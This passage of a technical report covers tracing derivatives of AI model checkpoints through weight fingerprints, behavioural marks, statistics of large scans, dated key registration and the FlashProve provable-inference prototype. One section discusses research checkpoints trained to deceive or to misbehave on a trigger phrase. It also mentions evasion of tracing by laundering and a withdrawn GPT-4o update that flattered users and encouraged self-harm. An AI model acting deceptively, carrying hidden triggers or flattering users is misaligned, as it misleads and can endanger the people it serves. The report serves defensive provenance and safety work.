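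| Leak of private weights | A thief, who does; later users, who often don't | Files if someone posts them, otherwise answers or nothing | The leak goes on | An innocent employee or customer takes the blame | Both |
| Hazardous research checkpoint | Careless republishers, who don't; people who want the hazard, who do | Files of public models | Someone runs a harmful model unawares | A repository removes a harmless model | Both |

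The usual problem in a company's model inventory is missing records. Help Net Security reports that companies rarely record how staff alter models after downloading them, so when something goes wrong, responders can't tell whether the fault came from the model, its parent or a later fine-tune. For this use, a method should be tested on ordinary reuse, with results ideally weighted by the changes the company's own staff make. However, a supplier that sells a modified copy as a model trained from scratch has a motive to disguise it, so the company needs either a method tested against laundering or a contract that gives it the weights and the training records.

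Someone tracing a flaw wants to find every derivative of the flawed model and can tolerate many false matches if testing each match for the flaw takes little effort. They need that test anyway, because later training may have removed the flaw. Black-box methods are a poor choice here because they miss most derivatives and because public weights can be compared directly.

In a licence dispute, the other side may have read the papers and can spend up to the cost of a legitimate model. The owner therefore needs a method that capable outsiders have tried to break, a very low false-alarm rate, and evidence that the accused can recheck. The method also has to work first through a chat interface and later on the weights.

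The thief may disguise a leaked model, but people who download it afterwards mostly behave like other hobbyists, as the users of Mistral's leaked model did. A weight comparison tested only on ordinary reuse can therefore find many descendants of a leak even if it fails on the thief's own copy. No method can find a copy that someone runs privately and never lets outsiders query.

### Research checkpoints trained to misbehave

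Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive, or to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, so they can study the behaviour and test ways of detecting it. If they publish the checkpoint, any warning about the behaviour is usually in the model card, which may be missing from later uploads.

Suppose someone downloads such a checkpoint, overlooks the warning, fine-tunes it on customer emails and publishes the result under a new name. This is benign drift, and because the person isn't trying to remove a mark, the mark doesn't have to be secret. The researchers can publish a trigger question and its reply, or a fingerprint of the weights, so any repository or user can check for them. A mark that doesn't rely on secrecy also keeps its value after the owner uses it. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, though, ordinary fine-tuning often erased memorised replies, so a weight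 comparison should back up the trigger question.

The weight comparison needs an extra step if the research checkpoint is itself a fine-tune of a popular base model. Suppose the researchers' training changed the base weights by 2%, and a later user's training changed them by another 2% in an unrelated direction. The resulting model has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the research checkpoint, while a harmless fine-tune of the same base, also changed by 2%, scores 0.9996. That gap is useless in practice because slightly more or less training would close it.

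Subtracting the base model's weights from both models before comparing them makes the difference obvious. The cosine between the remaining changes is about 0.71 for the descendant and about 0 for the harmless relative. If the user also rounds the descendant to 4 bits, which adds a change of about 6%, its score falls to 0.30, still far above chance. Bin Adil and Aamir use the same subtraction to analyze merges. The calculation assumes that separate fine-tunes change the weights in unrelated ways. That may not hold for models trained on similar data, so the threshold should be based on tests of such relatives.

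Someone who wants a checkpoint's hazardous behaviour can launder the checkpoint in any way, distil it, or apply the published training method to a clean model, which leaves no inherited weights to find. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. A small checkpoint trained to lie therefore probably gives a malicious person little that they couldn't make themselves. For most research checkpoints, careless republishing seems the more likely problem.

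The exception is a checkpoint with a rare and dangerous ability that would be expensive to reproduce. Even perfect tracing would be of limited help, because finding one copy doesn't remove the others. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. The company withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside tests found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because the weights are public and people download them more than three million times a month. For such a checkpoint, deciding who may have the weights is a much better safeguard than trying to recognise them later.

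### Why most matches in a large scan are false

Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models. Suppose the examiner screens 2 million of them, 200 of which derive from a hazardous checkpoint, using a test that catches 94% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, about what HuRef achieved on LeaFBench. The test would flag 188 derivatives and 19,998 unrelated models, so only 0.9% of its flags would be correct.

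A high published precision doesn't prevent this. Cisco's toolkit had a precision of 98.1% on a benchmark where half the pairs were related, but here only one model in 10,000 is related. The toolkit falsely matched one of 56 unrelated pairs, a rate of 1.8%, which would produce about 36,000 false flags in the scan. Because that rate is based on a single error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05% and 10%.

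The next table shows how adding a second test changes the results. For illustration, we assume the loosened test catches 99% of derivatives with a 5% false positive rate.

| Procedure | Derivatives found, of 200 | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 1% false positives | 188 | 19,998 | 0.9% |
| The same test, loosened | 198 | 99,990 | 0.2% |
| Two independent tests | 177 | 200 | 47% |
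| Two tests that share 30% of their false alarms | 177 | 5,999 | 2.9% |
| Three independent tests | 166 | 2 | 99% |

A second test removes most of the false flags, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Two comparisons of the same weights may well fail on the same models, for instance if two developers chose similar designs. A test of behaviour is more likely to be independent. Researchers who trained a model to misbehave on a certain phrase can try the phrase on each flagged model. This may miss descendants that have lost the behaviour, but those are less dangerous. Alternatively, the constrained test of Zhu and colleagues, with a threshold of one in a million, would leave an expected 0.02 of the 19,998 false flags, but it only helps if the architectures match and nobody has shuffled the neurons.

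The loosened row shows how many false matches a scan adds when it accepts weaker matches to resist laundering. The looser threshold finds ten more derivatives but also flags about 80,000 more unrelated models, or 8,000 for each additional derivative. Even after a second independent test at the original threshold, only about 16% of the remaining flags would be right, compared with 47% without the loosening. It is much better to measure something the launderer can't easily change than to lower the threshold on a method that doesn't.

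A single test would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,600 for half its flags to be right. To show a rate that low with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need about 32,000 comparisons with unrelated models and no errors. There may not be enough independently trained models for that. Cisco's first fingerprint database, which covers the better-known ones, lists about 150 base models in 45 families.

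False flags would also come in clusters. If a source happens to resemble an unrelated base model, the test will probably flag most of that model's fine-tunes too, perhaps thousands of them. The examiner can save work by clearing the base model first and then its whole family.

Casper and colleagues consider tracing models across a whole platform desirable but impractical with current methods, which would need millions of pairwise comparisons and have to keep up with perhaps thousands of uploads a day. They also list gaps that more computing wouldn't fill: most methods neglect merged models and distillation across architectures, can't measure how much each parent contributed, and need to become more robust against people who hide a model's origin.

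The same test is far more useful when the search is narrow. Suppose a company has 400 models, of which 20 derive from one with a known flaw. The test finds about 19 of them and raises about four false alarms, so 83% of its flags are right. If other evidence in a licence dispute already puts the chance of copying at 10%, a positive result raises it to 91%. But an owner who found the suspect by scanning two million models can't count that match again as independent confirmation. Without other evidence, the suspect is only one of about 20,000 flagged models.

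### False claims of ownership

The calculations so far assume that the accuser is honest. A dishonest accuser can attack the verification, for example by choosing the evidence after seeing the other party's model. They might collect ten questions that a competitor's model answers oddly and present them as marks they had planted. The token search that made two unrelated models look alike under HuRef exploited a similar weakness.

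A low false-alarm rate does not protect against this, because it applies only to a key chosen without looking at the suspect. If an innocent model matches a random key once in a thousand times, a claimant who tries 1,000 random keys has a 63% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Resistance to false claims, like robustness to laundering, depends on the worst case, which here is the most misleading key a claimant can choose.

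The main defence is to make claimants commit early. Before releasing a model, the owner gives a trusted third party a hash of the secret key and the verification rules. The hash reveals neither, but anyone can later use it to check that they haven't changed. A claim counts only if the owner registered the hash before the suspect model was available. The threshold for a match must also account for the number of registered keys. If someone has registered 1,000 keys for a model, each key needs a false-alarm rate of one in a million to keep the combined rate at one in a thousand. A judge can also choose fresh questions, as in iSeal, so that the claimant can't select the ones that happen to work.

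A thief can also add their own mark to a stolen model and then claim to be its owner. If both sides hand over their original files, the owner's mark should appear in both, and the thief's only in the thief's file. But the thief may hand over a doctored "original", so a dated registration is again the safest evidence. Most similarity scores can't show which model came from the other, because they are the same in both directions.

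An innocent developer's model can pick up a statistical mark from its training data. A dishonest owner could cause this deliberately by publishing large amounts of marked text for other developers to collect. A match on such a mark therefore needs support from a weight comparison.

### What records can add

Records can answer some questions that marks and fingerprints can't, although each kind depends on someone's cooperation.

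A signed list of file hashes won't expose a launderer, who will publish files without the signature. But a company can run only models with a valid signature from a supplier it trusts. It then doesn't have to detect unsigned models that have been disguised, because it rejects all unsigned models. A derivative can have a signature too, if whoever made it signs the new files together with the hash of the parent. This rule doesn't protect the company if a trusted supplier signs a false statement about where a model came from.

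A registry can hold these signed statements, along with fingerprints, dated keys and warnings. It could notify everyone who had registered a derivative of a flawed or hazardous checkpoint. Developers don't seem to be preparing for this. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, though developers may use some without reporting it.

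Access logs show who downloaded a checkpoint and when. If only 12 people had the weights, an investigator can start with those 12 instead of searching two million public models. But logs don't show what happened to a copy afterwards, and an intruder may avoid being logged or delete the entry.

Giving each recipient a separately marked copy can narrow the search further, but the more recipients there are, the lower the false-positive rate for each comparison has to be. With 12 recipients and a 1% rate, there is about a 10% chance that the test wrongly matches at least one of the 11 innocent recipients (1 − 0.99¹¹). Reducing that chance to one in a thousand requires a rate of about one in 11,000. Even a correct match shows only whose copy leaked, and someone may have stolen it from that recipient.

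An owner who has the leaked weights can identify their source from a very faint mark. Casper and colleagues mention methods that add a pattern of noise across a model's weights. Suppose each recipient's copy has its own pattern, 0.1% as large as the weights, and someone rounds the leaked copy to 4 bits, which changes the weights by 6%. The owner subtracts the unmarked original from the leaked copy and compares the remainder with each pattern. If the rounding is unrelated to the pattern, the cosine between the remainder and the right recipient's pattern is about 0.001/0.06, or 0.017. In one matrix of 16.8 million weights, that is nearly 70 standard deviations above chance.

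If two recipients average their copies, each pattern loses half its strength but remains easy to detect. If a thief rearranges the weights, the owner would have to undo the rearrangement before looking for the pattern. These figures come from arithmetic and don't replace an adversarial test, but they suggest that per-recipient marks suit a hazardous research checkpoint that goes to a few laboratories. The researchers control the release, can mark each copy in advance and keep the original for comparison.

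### FlashProve

A customer who pays for a hosted model can't check a file hash. The provider could sign each answer, but Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the signature would be a statement by the party under suspicion. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that replaces the provider's word with a mathematical proof. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

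The provider first computes a commitment, a short identifier that binds the provider to one exact set of weights without revealing them. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights give a particular next token. The customer checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

The team tested FlashProve on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security gives these figures for requests of 1,024 tokens:

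| Step | Size or time |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes, then valid for about 16 million requests |
| Commitment the customer downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Proof for each request | 18.78 MB |
| Speed of producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Computing per GPU, compared with ordinary processing of the prompt | About 72 to 94 times as much |

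At that speed, a request takes about nine seconds of H100 time, which costs about half a cent at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. That is cheap for an occasional audit but expensive for a service that answers millions of requests a day.

By default, FlashProve's proof checks only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that FlashProve doesn't verify the random sampling most chatbots use to choose between likely words, and that a reply the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that the customer must get the commitment from a trusted party, since a provider could otherwise supply one for a cheaper model.

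The tested model also differs slightly from what a commercial service would run. FlashProve needs whole-number arithmetic, because rounding in ordinary inference varies slightly with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of the model matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to change how it serves the model or accept the looser standard.

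Solberg and Song each present a rival to FlashProve, so they have a reason to stress its weaknesses, but their own systems have weaknesses too. Solberg's Sable proves every token of a reply, including the random choices, but its proofs leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model completely. Song's system works with ordinary inference and checks random samples of the computation. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

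For checkpoint identification, FlashProve is roughly like a file hash for a hosted model. It can confirm that a cooperating provider used one exact set of weights, which would help a company inventory its models or a safety evaluator check whether the public service runs the model they tested. It can't trace a disguised copy, because a thief can refuse to produce proofs, or commit to the altered weights under a new name and produce valid proofs for those.

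Proofs of this kind might still help in a licence dispute. A host that a court orders to hand over its weights could supply an unrelated model instead. A proof linking the service's answers to the weights the court inspects would make that substitution much harder. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the court would have to compel the host to produce proofs as well as weights.

### What a robustness claim should report

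The five uses need very different evidence, so the word "robust" means little on its own. A paper should report at least five things about each test. The table lists them, using as an example the adaptive test in *AttnDiff*, one of the few papers compared earlier that gives nearly all of this information.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | What they hold, and whether they publish the copy or host it | Someone with the weights of a derivative |
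| Knowledge | Whether they know the method, the test questions or the key, and can rehearse on a spare copy | The method and 12 to 48 of the test sentence pairs |
| Budget | Computing, data and number of attempts | 96 training steps on one pair of models |
| Utility lost | Quality before and after, compared with an ordinary change | Perplexity fell from 27.7 to between 22.0 and 23.7; ordinary fine-tuning reached about 19.8 |
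| Error rates | Misses and false alarms at a threshold fixed in advance, with the number of models | At 0.90, in a separate test, no false alarms among 33 unrelated models and 8 misses among 36 ordinary derivatives |

The number of models tested matters as much as the measured false-alarm rate. A test that raises no false alarms on 33 models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. That rate might be acceptable if the test is one piece of evidence in a dispute over two named models, but in a scan of two million models it could mean more than 170,000 false flags.

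For a claim about ordinary reuse, the first three items are simple, since there is no adversary. The paper should instead list the changes it tried, how many models underwent each, and whether any underwent several in a row. For a claim about laundering, it should also state who made the attack and what happened when the attackers could change their approach after a failure. If the method is meant to support accusations, the error rates should include results from a test in which a dishonest claimant can choose the key.
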